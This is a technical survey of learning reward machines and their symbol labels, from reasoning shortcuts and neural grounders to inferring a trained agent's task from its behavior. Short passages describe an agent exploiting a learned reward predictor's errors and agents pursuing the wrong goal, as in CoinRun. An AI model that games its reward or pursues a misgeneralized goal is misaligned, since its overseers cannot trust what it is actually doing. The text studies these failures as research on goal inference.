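Suppose an agent knows that its task is to collect a gem and then a pickaxe, but it sees only images and does not know what either object looks like. It visits a cell that looks like A, then one that looks like B, and receives the reward at B. If these are the only two objects, A must be the gem and B the pickaxe.

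Umili, Argenziano and colleagues (2023) used this inference to train a neural network in *Visual Reward Machines*, and Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) developed the method further in *Neural Reward Machines*. The network, called a grounder, replaces L and gives every symbol σ a probability P(σ | s) in each state s. Exactly one symbol is true at a time, and one symbol can mean "nothing here". The independent-updating formula, which misled the mining robot by counting one fact several times, turns these probabilities into a probability for each node. Each node has a reward, so the predicted probability of a reward is the total probability of the nodes that give it.

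The formula contains only sums and products, so one can calculate how a small change in any P(σ | s) would change the predicted reward. Training compares predicted and observed rewards and adjusts the grounder, while the machine stays fixed. The double counting fades as the grounder's probabilities approach 0 or 1.

In the example, let g_A and g_B be the probabilities that the grounder gives to "gem" for images A and B, and let "pickaxe" get the rest. The predicted probability that the trip A, B completes the task is

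g_A · (1 − g_B).

An untrained grounder with both values at 0.5 predicts 0.25. Since the reward did arrive, training pushes the product toward 1, which it reaches only when g_A = 1 and g_B = 0. By then the grounder has learned to recognize both objects without any labeled images.

If the agent may collect the two objects in either order, the prediction becomes

g_A · (1 − g_B) + (1 − g_A) · g_B.

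This equals 1 at g_A = 1 and g_B = 0, but also at g_A = 0 and g_B = 1, and the grounder predicts rewards perfectly with either solution. The random starting weights determine which one it learns. If g_A starts at 0.6 and g_B at 0.5, training lowers g_B and the grounder learns the correct labels. If g_A starts at 0.4 instead, training raises g_B, and the grounder labels the gem a pickaxe and the pickaxe a gem.

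### Reasoning shortcuts

A wrong assignment of symbols that still predicts every reward is a reasoning shortcut. Formally, it is a map α from symbols to symbols, other than the identity, such that replacing each true symbol σ with α(σ) leaves the machine's rewards unchanged on every trace in the data. With two symbols there are only four maps to check:

| Assignment | Gem and pickaxe in any order | Gem, then pickaxe |
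|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Fits | Fits |
| Swapped | Fits | Predicts no reward for gem, pickaxe |
| Both called "gem" | Predicts no reward for gem, pickaxe | Predicts no reward for gem, pickaxe |
| Both called "pickaxe" | Predicts no reward for gem, pickaxe | Predicts no reward for gem, pickaxe |

The swap occurred in the 2023 experiments by Umili and colleagues, which used a small grid inspired by the video game Minecraft. The agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem in any order and then go to a door, while avoiding lava. They trained the grounder on images and rewards from 32 simulated episodes and tested it on another 8. It could not reach full accuracy on single images because nothing in the rewards distinguishes the gem from the pickaxe, but it could still predict whole reward sequences correctly. Eight test episodes are very few, but more episodes would not have removed the confusion,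 because it follows from the task itself.

One can therefore check whether the meaning of a task's symbols can be learned from the task before collecting any data. In the 2024 paper, Umili and colleagues count the maps that preserve the rewards on every possible trace, and call the incorrect maps among them "unremovable" shortcuts. Five symbols allow 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. Their algorithm tests each map on short traces, drops it at the first wrong reward, and extends the traces only where a longer one could give new information. This took under a second per task on average, compared with around seven minutes for brute force.

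The published counts include the correct map, and one can work out where they come from:

| Task, with five symbols a to e | Maps that preserve all rewards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a and b in any order | 54 | a and b can swap (2 ways), and c, d and e can each become any of the three (27 ways) |
| a, then b | 27 | Only c, d and e are free |
| a, b and c in any order | 24 | Six orders of a, b and c, and four ways to assign d and e |
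| a and b in any order, never c | 8 | a and b can swap, and there are four ways to assign d and e |
| a, then b, never c | 4 | Only d and e are free |

More demanding tasks thus leave fewer shortcuts. Umili and colleagues regard an average of about 27 out of 3,125 maps as low, and conclude that their tasks are suitable for learning symbols. That is reasonable for training an agent on one task, since none of these maps changes a reward. But for someone who wants to know what the symbols mean, the share of maps that remain matters less than which ones they are, because a single map that swaps two symbols is enough to make them report that an agent is looking for gems when it is looking for pickaxes.

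The count is also a best case because it assumes that every trace can occur. In the building where the agent can reach the office only after passing the coffee machine, a grounder could label every blank cell "coffee". The reward machine would move to its "has coffee" node too early, but the agent would still receive the predicted reward each time it reached the office, provided that there are no rewards along the way.

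In reinforcement-learning tests, agents with a learned grounder earned almost as much reward as agents with the true labeling function, and generally much more than agents with a recurrent network for memory. The tests covered eight tasks on a grid, shown to the agent as either coordinates or images. Agents received extra rewards for each step closer to completion, because Umili and colleagues had found that a reward only at the end taught the grounder too little. The grid's layout was also fixed. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that learning a symbol then amounts to recognizing a single image.

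### Training on many tasks

Pannacci and colleagues used neither simplification. They placed the objects at random in every episode and gave a reward of 1 when the agent satisfied its formula, −1 when it made the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. They relied instead on training with 10,000 known LTL formulas, using one grounder for all of them.

Many tasks help because a shortcut has to fit all of them. The task "a, then b" leaves 27 possible maps, and so does "c, then d", but together they leave only the correct one. The first task fixes a and b and limits e to c, d or e, while the second fixes c and d and limits e to a, b or e, so e can only map to itself.

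In the Minecraft-like grid, the grounder consistently converged within a million frames, 5% of a training run. The agents then did as well as agents given the true labels, even on formulas longer than any in training. In FlatWorld, a continuous plane with colored zones, the grounder exceeded 95% accuracy. Most of the difficulty was in judging whether the agent was close enough to a zone to count as inside it. On the hardest new formulas with nothing to avoid, agents using the grounder had an average return of 0.930, compared with 0.983 for agents given the true labels.

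In one FlatWorld test, where the tasks also included a zone to avoid, every agent failed, even those given the true labels, but the grounder's accuracy still exceeded 95%. An agent can therefore behave poorly even when its labels are accurate. The swapped gem and pickaxe show that labels can also be wrong when the reward predictions are accurate.

All of this requires knowing the formula behind each reward. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) remove that requirement by training the machine's transitions and rewards together with the grounder. They replace each table of transitions with adjustable probabilities and use a "temperature" setting to push these toward 0 or 1, so the result resembles an ordinary finite-state machine. The user chooses only the number of nodes and symbols.

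Their agents generally received more reward during training than agents with recurrent networks, and it made little difference whether the machine had 5 nodes or 30. But training reward does not show what the symbols stand for. When the machine is unknown, any reordering of the five symbols fits equally well if the machine's transitions change to match, so there are 5! = 120 equivalent solutions. These solutions differ only in how the symbols are named, which is harmless by itself, but a person still has to name the symbols. Dewidar and Umili also gave the learner the true number of symbols, which they describe as unrealistic for many real problems.

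### Learning from labeled trajectories

A more direct approach is to label some data and train a classifier. Li, Klassen and colleagues, in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a 2025 paper, make this classifier the only source of reward. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns a labeling function L̂ from recorded trajectories whose true labels are known.
2. A person writes a reward machine over the same propositions.
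3. The agent acts in the environment, labels each state with L̂, runs the machine on those labels, and learns from the rewards that come out.

The environment pays no reward at any point. This makes the method unusual, since most work without a labeling function relies on external rewards.

An agent that starts by acting at random may never lift a box, so it may never see a label that moves the machine forward. The researchers therefore use the same recordings to learn two value functions per proposition, which estimate how close each state is to making the proposition true and to making it false. The value of "p or q" is the larger of the values of p and q, and the value of "p and q" is the smaller. With five propositions, ten functions give estimates for all 2³² (about 4 billion) logically distinct conditions.

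These estimates can be wrong. For example, an agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to "red" and to "triangle", but it may be far from a red triangle. However, the estimates only guide exploration, and the machine and L̂ still define the task.

Li and colleagues tested the method in two environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid of colored shapes. It has five propositions, and its training data were 5,000 trajectories of random movement. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Its eleven propositions record which drawers are open, which boxes the arm is lifting and which box is in which drawer. The researchers recorded 350 trajectories by steering the arm by hand, and they did not deliberately involve more than one box in any of them.

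| Task | Best return in the recordings | Average return after training |
|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: red, green and blue triangles in order, repeatedly | 3 | 5.36 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, in a fixed order of colors | 1 | 0.94 |
| DrawerWorld: hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 |
| DrawerWorld: lift the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 |
| DrawerWorld: find the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 1 | 0.61 |

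No recording contains anything like a success on the fourth task. The agent could still learn it because learning L̂ requires examples of the relevant states, not of the whole sequence. An arm holding the green box looks much the same whatever happened before. A network trained on the same recordings to predict the rewards of whole tasks lacked this advantage. In DrawerWorld, it predicted high returns for behavior that earned almost no reward, and the agent learned to exploit those errors.

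The "limited data" still amounts to about 2.5 million truth values in GeoGrid, from 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps with five propositions. A handcrafted labeling function, rather than people, produced the labels in both environments. The agent therefore still needs the ground-truth function, but only for a fixed set of recordings before training starts. Li and colleagues suggest crowdsourced labels as a practical substitute, which would bring back the noise that their experiments avoided.

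### Formulas over raw variables

Symbolic reward machines use guards on the raw state in place of labels. In the version with templates, Krug and Neider ask the user only for the general form of a guard. Their experiments use a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound for every variable:

b₁ ≤ x < b₂ and b₃ ≤ y < b₄.

A guard may also require the state to lie outside its box. The box's bounds are unknowns, and a solver that handles both arithmetic and logic searches for bounds, transitions and rewards that together reproduce every stored trajectory.

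In one experiment, a robot in a larger OfficeWorld had to visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On a grid, the learned machines gave the right reward on every trajectory that could occur, whether the user had listed the guards or supplied only the template. In a continuous version of the same building, the machine that was learned from templates misplaced the edges of the first office by up to about 0.002 of a cell's width. It was therefore not formally equivalent to the true machine, but an error that small is unlikely to mislead a reader. Policies were optimal on the grid, and good but not optimal in continuous environments.

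These machines are readable and accurate, but Krug and Neider's comparison with ordinary reward machines suggests that the labeling problem remains, because a list of guards is a labeling function in a different notation. When both kinds of machine were given in advance, agents trained on them performed identically from the same random seeds. The researchers had expected this, since one can turn a symbolic machine into an ordinary one by naming each guard and adding a function that evaluates it.

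Templates leave more to the solver, but the user still chooses the variables, the shape of the guards and the number of guards per node. The convergence theorem requires that the templates can express the true guards. In a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the car must climb the right-hand mountain, come almost to a stop in the valley and then climb the left-hand one. A box can describe the stop only because velocity is one of the state variables, since bounds on position alone could not distinguish a slow car from a fast one.

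Relations between objects are harder. Suppose an agent has to come within a meter of a moving ball, and the state lists the positions of both. No single box over those coordinates describes "within a meter", because the right bounds for the agent depend on where the ball is. A single bound is enough if the user adds the distance to the ball as a variable, but the user must already have guessed most of the proposition to do that.

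### Propositions written or judged by language models

A language model can help with the reward machine, the list of propositions or the labels, but success with one does not imply success with the others.

Li and colleagues tested the first of these in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. They described four GeoGrid tasks in English and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o3, to write the reward machines, five times each. o3 was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but always failed on the one with six objects, whose reference machine has 10 nodes and 18 transitions. Each failed attempt had just one wrong transition. The prompt listed and explained every proposition, such as "red" for a cell with a red object, so the models had to arrange the propositions correctly but didn't have to decide whether any of them was true.

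The accuracies that Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured in *RM-VLM* are more informative about labeling itself. They were 99.6% on a plain grid and 85.7% on robot-arm scenes. Vision-language models need no labeled trajectories, and a user can add a proposition by writing a sentence.

Labels with high individual accuracy can still produce many wrong verdicts when they feed a temporal rule. Suppose a rule forbids some event, and a labeler wrongly reports the event in 0.4% of steps. If the errors are independent, a harmless log of 100 steps passes with probability 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67, so a third of harmless logs appear to break the rule. With false reports in 14.3% of steps, only 21% of harmless ten-step logs pass. For a rule of the form "eventually p", one false report of p makes a failure look like a success. Real errors include misses and tend to cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but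 they show why 99.6% accuracy can be too low for long logs.

Logs of language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, are easier to label in some respects. For the rule "no deletion until there is a backup", a short program can find every call to a deletion tool without a model's judgment. But a call may fail, and an agent can also delete files by running a script, which leaves no deletion call in the log. Other rules depend on what a message means. For "no payment until the user has agreed", the log may show the payment plainly, but a person or a model has to judge whether "sounds fine, I'll check tonight" counts as agreement. The temporal part of such a rule is exact, but if that judgment is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too.

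### What is available to an observer

Someone who sees only a trained agent's behavior can use some of these replacements and not others:

| Replacement | What someone has to supply | Available from behavior alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Known machine and rewards | The machine, its symbols and the observed rewards | No, because the machine is what the observer wants to find |
| Learned machine and rewards | The number of symbols and the observed rewards | No, unless a record of rewards exists |
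| Labeled trajectories | A list of propositions and true labels for a sample | Yes, for anything people can recognize |
| Formulas over raw variables | Variables, and guards or templates | The formulas are, if the log contains the variables, but not the rewards used to fit them |
| Language or vision-language models | Descriptions of the propositions, and images or text to judge | Yes, but with errors that nothing in the method corrects |

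Even with a record of training rewards, the observer would learn labels that fit the designers' task. In CoinRun, it would learn a label for reaching the coin, whether or not the agent has learned to pursue it.

The remaining sources of labels are labeled trajectories and pretrained models, and in both cases people supply the meaning of each proposition. When rewards are available, a bad labeling eventually predicts a reward that doesn't arrive, but neither of these sources provides a similar check. Without rewards, the observer has to test a labeling against the agent's choices of action, as Shehab and colleagues (2026) do when they search for the labels and the reward machine together.

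## What an agent's behavior reveals with the labels given and with the labels unknown

An observer who cannot see the rewards can still compare what an agent does in the same place after different histories. In the patrol task, an agent that has just entered room A heads for room B. If it comes back to the same cell after visiting B, it heads for room C.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) builds a reward machine from such differences when the labels are known. Shehab and colleagues (2026) do the same when the labels are unknown. Both papers use the patrol task, so comparing them shows what the labels contribute.

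### Behavior as a tree of histories

The 2025 method starts from the prefix tree policy, π(a | s, σ), which gives the probability of each action a in state s after the label trace σ. The possible traces form a tree, and the policy's depth-l restriction covers those with at most l labels. The observer has this restricted policy, the labels and the environment, but doesn't see the rewards or the reward machine's nodes.

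Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes an entropy-regularized return,

E Σ γᵗ [rₜ + λ H(π(· | sₜ, uₜ))].

H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ > 0 sets how much the agent values randomness. This objective has exactly one optimal policy,

π(a | s, u) = exp((Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u)) / λ),

where Q(s, u, a) is the expected return after action a, including entropy, and V(s, u) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. This form helps the observer. An ordinary optimal agent reveals only which action is best, but this one also reveals by how much.

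Even the complete prefix tree policy may be consistent with several reward machines. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a labeled environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. For example, adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change the optimal policies, because it favors no action over another.

In a building where the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, an agent tasked with getting coffee and then reaching the office makes the same choices in every cell as an agent tasked only with reaching the office. "Coffee, then office" and "office" are therefore policy-equivalent in that building.

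### From differences in behavior to a machine

A negative example is a pair of label traces after which the agent's action probabilities differ in some state. In the patrol task, the traces "A" and "A, B, A" form a negative example, so they must end in different nodes, like the traces at (4,6) in the coffee task.

The search uses a yes-or-no variable b(i, p, j) for every node i, symbol p and node j, which is true if p leads from i to j. With four nodes and four symbols, the patrol task has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. For each symbol, the variables form a matrix, and multiplying the matrices along a trace gives the node where the trace ends. The SAT solver has to satisfy two kinds of constraint:

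- Each symbol leads from each node to exactly one node.
- The two traces of every negative example end in different nodes.

Like JIRP's SAT search, this one looks for the smallest machine that works, but it only has to distinguish certain traces, whereas JIRP's has to reproduce the rewards. A separate step then finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Only that step uses the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption that the agent is optimal.

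Agents can act for any length of time, so the observer needs to know when it is safe to stop deepening the tree. Shehab and colleagues prove that a depth of

|S| · u_max²

is enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a candidate machine satisfies every negative example up to that depth but fails on a longer one. It sends two traces to the same node although the agent acts differently after them.
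2. Run the environment, the true machine and the candidate side by side. At each step they are in some combination of a state, a true node and a candidate node. There are at most |S| · u_max² combinations.
3. A longer trace must repeat a combination. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter trace that ends in the same combination.
4. Repeating the cuts brings both traces down to the allowed depth. The candidate still sends them to the same node, and the agent still acts differently after them.
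5. The shortened pair is thus a negative example that the candidate should already have satisfied, which is a contradiction.

For the patrol task, with 16 cells and four nodes, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256. Nobody could list all traces of that length, but in practice the observer can stop much earlier, once all remaining solutions are policy-equivalent.

That happened at depth 6, where the solver found six solutions. All six are the same machine with its nodes numbered differently, because the encoding fixes the initial node as node 1 and the other three can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. Dropping repeated labels reduced the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver still found the true machine.

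The depth an observer needs depends more on the layout of the environment than on its size. In a second version, a hallway H separates the rooms and the grid has only nine cells. The bound falls to 144, but the search had to go to depth 9 instead of 6. The shortest trace that reaches the last node is A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C.

### When success and failure look the same

A block-stacking task shows how policy-equivalent reward machines can differ. Three colored blocks can be stacked on three piles in 60 configurations. The agent must build configuration 1 and then configuration 2, after which it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through a bad configuration on the way, it receives 0.2 immediately and nothing afterward. The true reward machine has four nodes: the start, configuration 1 built, success, and failure.

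Once the agent has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its rewards, so the entropy bonus makes it act uniformly at random. It therefore behaves the same after success as after failure. With at most three nodes and a depth-8 policy, the search recovers a machine that puts both outcomes in one node. With four nodes, more than 1,000 solutions are consistent with the same policy.

Shehab and colleagues conclude from this number that recovering a four-node machine requires a deeper policy. Greater depth may well eliminate some solutions, but it can't leave only the true machine and its renamings. A history that ends in success and one that ends in failure never form a negative example, however long they are, so the three-node machine with an unused fourth node fits at every depth.

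The merged machine can still represent the agent's preference for success. The agent steers toward configuration 2 and away from the bad one before reaching either, and different rewards for reaching the two would produce this behavior. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a single reward of 100 would motivate the same behavior. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent still receives rewards after it finishes.

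### From a complete policy to recorded behavior

In practice, an observer has to estimate the action probabilities from recorded trajectories. Shehab and colleagues count two traces as a negative example only if the estimated difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Their confidence bound requires a lot of data. In the block world, which has nine actions, if the action probabilities after two traces differ by 0.4 in total, the observer needs about 500 visits to the same state after each trace to confirm the difference at the 5% level.

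In a simpler stacking task, with three configurations to build in order and no bad one, 1,000 trajectories left 24 solutions, 5,000 left four, and a million left two, which are the true machine up to renaming. In the task with the bad configuration, both 1,000 and a million trajectories left four solutions. Up to renaming, these are two different three-node machines. One is the merged machine from before. In the other, passing through the bad configuration doesn't change the node, even though doing so is a fatal mistake in the task.

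The observer could have settled the matter by comparing the agent's behavior in configuration 1 after a detour through the bad configuration with its behavior there after a detour that avoided it. But an agent that has made the fatal mistake acts at random, so it seldom takes the route needed for this comparison. Behavior is therefore poor evidence about prohibitions that the agent respects.

Some estimated negative examples will be false, and a single false one can leave the solver with no solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore use weighted MAX-SAT, which satisfies as many negative examples as possible instead of requiring all. They tested it on a simulated two-jointed robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They extracted 1,472 negative examples from a million trajectories, and 1.9% of these examples were false. The ordinary solver found no solution,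 while MAX-SAT found two machines up to renaming. They got the same two machines after using the true machine to remove the false examples, so the remaining ambiguity came from missing evidence.

The experiment closest to the problem of an unknown goal used real mice. Thirsty mice explored a dark maze with 127 locations, and the researchers labeled one location "water", one "home" and all others "intermediate". The method found a single two-node machine from 200 trajectories of 22 steps each. In this machine, a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home, which agrees with earlier studies of the same animals.

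However, the rewards that the method fitted to this machine explain the mice's behavior poorly. The distance between the policy these rewards imply and the observed policy was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a random policy. Allowing three nodes gave a distance of 2.71. The data were sparse, with about 92% of the estimated action probabilities at zero, so the poor fit isn't strong evidence against the machine. But the machine is supported mainly by its agreement with what biologists already believed, and the researchers had chosen labels that could express that belief.

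### Adding the labels to the unknowns

Shehab and colleagues (2026) remove the labeling function. The observer now has a history policy, π(a | s, τ), where τ is the sequence of states the agent has visited. Negative examples are pairs of state sequences instead of pairs of label traces.

The added variables, L(p, k), record whether state k has symbol p, and each state has exactly one symbol. If state k has symbol p, entering k affects the machine the same way p does. The first state always gets symbol 1, which removes some solutions that differ only in the names of the symbols.

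The proof of the sufficient depth still works when each machine has its own labeling. A state still determines which symbol each machine reads, so one can cut out repeated combinations as before. The bound is again |S| · u_max².

The number of possible histories becomes a problem much sooner. On the patrol grid, there are about 382,000 state sequences up to depth 9, and they form 414 million negative examples, which take up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 for each final state. They also developed an active method that chooses which histories to ask about:

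1. Solve the problem at a shallow depth and keep a sample of the solutions.
2. Generate pairs of longer histories that end in the same state.
3. For each pair, count how many of the sampled solutions send both histories to the same node and how many send them to different nodes.
4. Look up the agent's policy for the 250 pairs that divide the sample most evenly.
5. Where the policy differs, add the pair as a negative example, solve again, and move one step deeper.

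If a pair of histories that divides the solutions evenly turns out to be a negative example, it eliminates about half of them. If the policy is the same after both histories, the observer learns nothing, because two different nodes can produce the same behavior, as the success and failure nodes do in the block world.

In the pick-and-drop task, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid goes back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. At depth 3 there were over 150,000 solutions. At depth 9 there were 12, all renamings of the true machine with the true grouping of cells. The active method started from 10,000 of the solutions at depth 3. When it sampled 100 solutions at a time, it reached the correct set in all 15 trials by depth 12. Choosing pairs at random found no useful constraints by depth 20.

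### One patrol task, with and without labels

The two patrol experiments use the same task, with a 4 × 4 grid of four rooms, four movement actions with occasional slips, and the same order of rooms. Depth also means the same thing in both, because each step adds one state and one label. Shehab and colleagues do not state whether the 2026 search ignored repeated labels, but in 2025 that choice made no difference to the machine they recovered.

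| | Labels given (2025) | Labels unknown (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no variables | 64 | 128 |
| Solutions at depth 6 | 6 | 1,152 |
| Different solutions at depth 6, up to renaming | 1 | 32 |
| Depth at which only renamings remain | 6 | 9 |
| Solutions at that depth | 6 | 36 |
| Solver time at that depth | 7 seconds | about 2 hours |

The 36 solutions come from pairing each of the six ways to number the nodes with each of the six ways to name the symbols. Dividing 1,152 by 36 gives the 32 different combinations of machine and labeling that still fit at depth 6.

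The given labels therefore reduced the depth needed by three steps. With them, the observer knows that all four cells of room B affect the task in the same way, so anything learned from one cell applies to the other three. Without labels, the observer has to infer this cell by cell from the agent's behavior, and six steps are presumably too few to test every cell at every stage of the patrol.

The labels also supplied names, which the 2026 method can't recover. The method found the four groups of cells as well in irregular rooms shaped like Tetris pieces as in square ones.

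The active method mostly reached the same result. Five perfect halvings would reduce the 1,152 solutions at depth 6 to 36. With samples of 200 solutions, 29 of 30 trials had found the correct set by depth 13, and with samples of 100, 25 of 30 had. Random pairs still left an average of 378 solutions. The active method took about an hour, most of it spent solving the problem at depth 6.

### The number of symbols determines the grouping

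The search was also given the number of symbols to use. Recovering the rooms depends on that number, because the negative examples only make the search distinguish between histories, and no constraint requires two states to share a symbol.

To see what follows from this, take any solution and pick a symbol p that several states share. Add a new symbol p′ that has the same effect as p at every node:

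δᵤ(u, p′) = δᵤ(u, p) for all u.

Changing the label of some states from p to p′, while leaving the first state as it was, does not change how any state moves the machine. Every history therefore ends in the same node as before, and every negative example is still satisfied. The optional rule about repeated labels still holds because p′ copies the transitions of p. So splitting a proposition in two always gives another valid solution, whatever the depth of the policy.

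If the limit on the patrol task were five symbols instead of four, the solver could divide any one of the four rooms into two parts, in 4 × 7 = 28 ways. Each division allows 24 ways to name the symbols and six ways to number the nodes, which would add 4,032 solutions. With 16 symbols, one per cell, the solver could divide each room in 15 ways, so at least 15⁴ = 50,625 groupings would fit the agent's behavior perfectly, and only one of them matches the four rooms.

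Shehab and colleagues don't state their limit on the number of symbols, but their results imply it was four. Exactly 36 solutions remained in the patrol task, which is only possible with four symbols. The 12 solutions in the pick-and-drop task are two ways to number the nodes times six ways to name the symbols, which means three nodes and four symbols. Four is the true number in both tasks, so the experiments removed the labeling function but kept the number of symbols it uses.

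The paper notes that an observer who doesn't know the number of symbols can always allow as many as there are states. This works for finding a policy-equivalent machine, since every split solution predicts the same behavior, but not for finding out which states belong together. The active method would also never stop, because it stops only when all solutions are renamings of one another.

A natural remedy is to look for the smallest number of symbols that works, as the 2025 algorithm does with nodes. This would have succeeded in the patrol task, because any three-symbol solution would also count as a four-symbol solution with one symbol unused, and none of the 36 solutions left a symbol unused.

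Minimizing the number of symbols groups together states that have the same effect on the machine, and these groups may be coarser than the designer's propositions. In the coffee task, OfficeWorld's nine labels would reduce to four: coffee, office, decoration and everything else, including mail and the four marked places. This grouping is a reasonable account of what the task depends on. But using fewer symbols can require more nodes. In the corridor without a proposition for coffee, for example, an extra node counted blank steps instead. An observer would then have to decide whether to minimize symbols or nodes, and either result may differ from what the agent itself represents.

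### What recovery requires

The result that a reward machine and its labels can both be recovered from behavior rests on several conditions, which the grid worlds satisfy by design:

- **A finite environment with recognizable states.** The observer has to know when the agent is in the same state again. Even the two-jointed arm needed a division into 17.4 million cells, and camera images almost never repeat exactly. The transition probabilities matter only for recovering the reward values.
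- **A policy that depends on the past only through the node.** If the policy is known exactly, any difference counts, even in the tenth decimal place. A trained network with slight, irrelevant traces of memory would produce a flood of negative examples and a machine with far too many nodes.
- **Optimal, entropy-regularized behavior.** This is necessary for the reward values, though not for the nodes. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers recovered rewards with the same discount factor and the same λ that they had used to generate the agent's behavior. An outside observer would have to guess both.
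- **Access to the policy after arbitrary histories.** The active method asks how the agent would act after histories that it might never produce on its own. This is feasible with a simulator and a copy of the agent, but not with a fixed log.
- **Limits on the number of nodes and symbols.** The limit on nodes can be generous if the observer then looks for the smallest machine. The limit on symbols has to be exact, or the observer needs a rule for choosing among the groupings.

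Shehab and colleagues describe their 2026 work as a foundation rather than a finished practical method. They mention finite data and continuous environments as open problems, and suggest learning the labels from the internal representations of pretrained models.

### Learning propositions from imperfect demonstrations

An earlier method needs much less access to the agent but assumes more about the propositions. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) learns an LTL formula from a few successful robot paths. The demonstrator satisfies an unknown formula while trying, perhaps imperfectly, to keep a cost such as path length low. Each proposition means that the robot is inside some region of space, and the learner has to find the regions, the formula and the unknown parts of the cost. A journal version,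 *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, followed in 2021.

The method finds the regions using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations that a path has to satisfy if no small change can improve it without breaking a constraint. If a robot takes a detour when a straighter path would be shorter, some constraint must rule out the straighter path, so the detour is evidence for the edge of a region that the robot had to enter or avoid.

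The method finds the formula by searching for counterexamples. Given a candidate formula, it looks for a path that satisfies the candidate at a lower cost than the demonstration. If it finds one with a much lower cost, the candidate is probably wrong, because the demonstrator would have had no reason to choose the higher-cost path. Suppose a log contains only successful coffee trips. The smallest reward machine that fits its rewards is "office", but the formula "eventually office" fails once cost is considered, because going straight to the office would have been shorter. Cost thus provides the negative evidence that a log of successes lacks, except where the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, so no shorter path exists.

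With few demonstrations, a learner of this kind might confuse an obstacle with a region the robot was supposed to visit, since either can explain a detour. This error would be more serious than a renaming because it would reverse what the task requires at both places.

Chou and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the number of propositions and the general shape of their regions. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the limit on symbols in the 2026 paper. Without them, two smaller boxes joined by "or" could replace one box and explain the same paths. Unlike in the grid-world method, evidence about one point of a region also constrains the points around it, because the shape is fixed. However, the learner can only find propositions whose regions have that shape.

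Later methods relax other assumptions. Shehab and colleagues call their 2026 framework the first to learn both the labels and the reward machine using only sequences of states. The restriction to state sequences is important because earlier work, cited by Dewidar and Umili, used logic programming to learn an automaton together with the events that trigger it in finite symbolic environments. Dewidar and Umili's own neural method needs the rewards.

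Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, keep a given vocabulary but allow for wrong labels in the demonstrations. Their method looks for a minimal formula that, for each recorded trace, is consistent with at least one trace differing from it in no more than a set number of truth values. With OfficeWorld's eight propositions, a trace of four labels contains 32 truth values, so allowing one error gives 33 possible traces. If a detector misses the coffee machine on a successful trip, these can include a version with the coffee label restored, provided that "coffee" is in the vocabulary. When the traces were uncertain, the method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did.

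## Whether the observer's propositions are the ones the agent acts on

A designer who specifies a task decides what its propositions mean, so the labels are true by definition. An observer who infers a trained agent's goal has no such authority. The observer can establish that the agent is at the coffee machine, but that doesn't show that "at the coffee machine" plays any part in the agent's choices. The problem can be set out as an argument:

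1. An inferred reward machine describes the goal in the observer's propositions, because labels are its only input.
2. The agent's behavior depends on the distinctions that its own training produced.
3. These distinctions and the observer's propositions can agree in every state the observer has seen and differ in others.
4. A machine can therefore fit all the recorded behavior and still predict the wrong action in a new state.

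The first premise follows from the definition of a reward machine, and the second is hard to deny for a neural network. The third depends on the case. It held for the CoinRun agents, for which "coin" and "end" were true together until someone moved the coin.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the third premise a formal counterpart. They prove that if two goals call for the same behavior throughout training but very different behavior elsewhere, a training method that could output any agent optimal in training could output one that pursues the wrong goal. This shows only that the failure is possible. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and the proof doesn't establish how often they favor the wrong one.

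### Gold or glitter

The mining robot of Li and colleagues assigned a cell of iron pyrite a 0.6 probability of containing gold. Its designers had defined the reward, so they could tell that digging there was a mistake. Suppose instead that nobody knows what the robot was trained for, and an observer watches it in a mine with cells of gold, pyrite and dull rock. It digs in the nearest cell of gold or pyrite, never in dull rock, and takes what it finds to the depot. Its goal could be to collect gold, which it confuses with pyrite, or to collect anything shiny.

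Each explanation corresponds to a labeling and a machine:

| | Wants gold, mistakes pyrite for it | Wants anything that glitters |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a dig in gold | {gold} | {gold} |
| Label for a dig in pyrite | {gold} | {pyrite} |
| Machine | Gold, then depot | Gold or pyrite, then depot |

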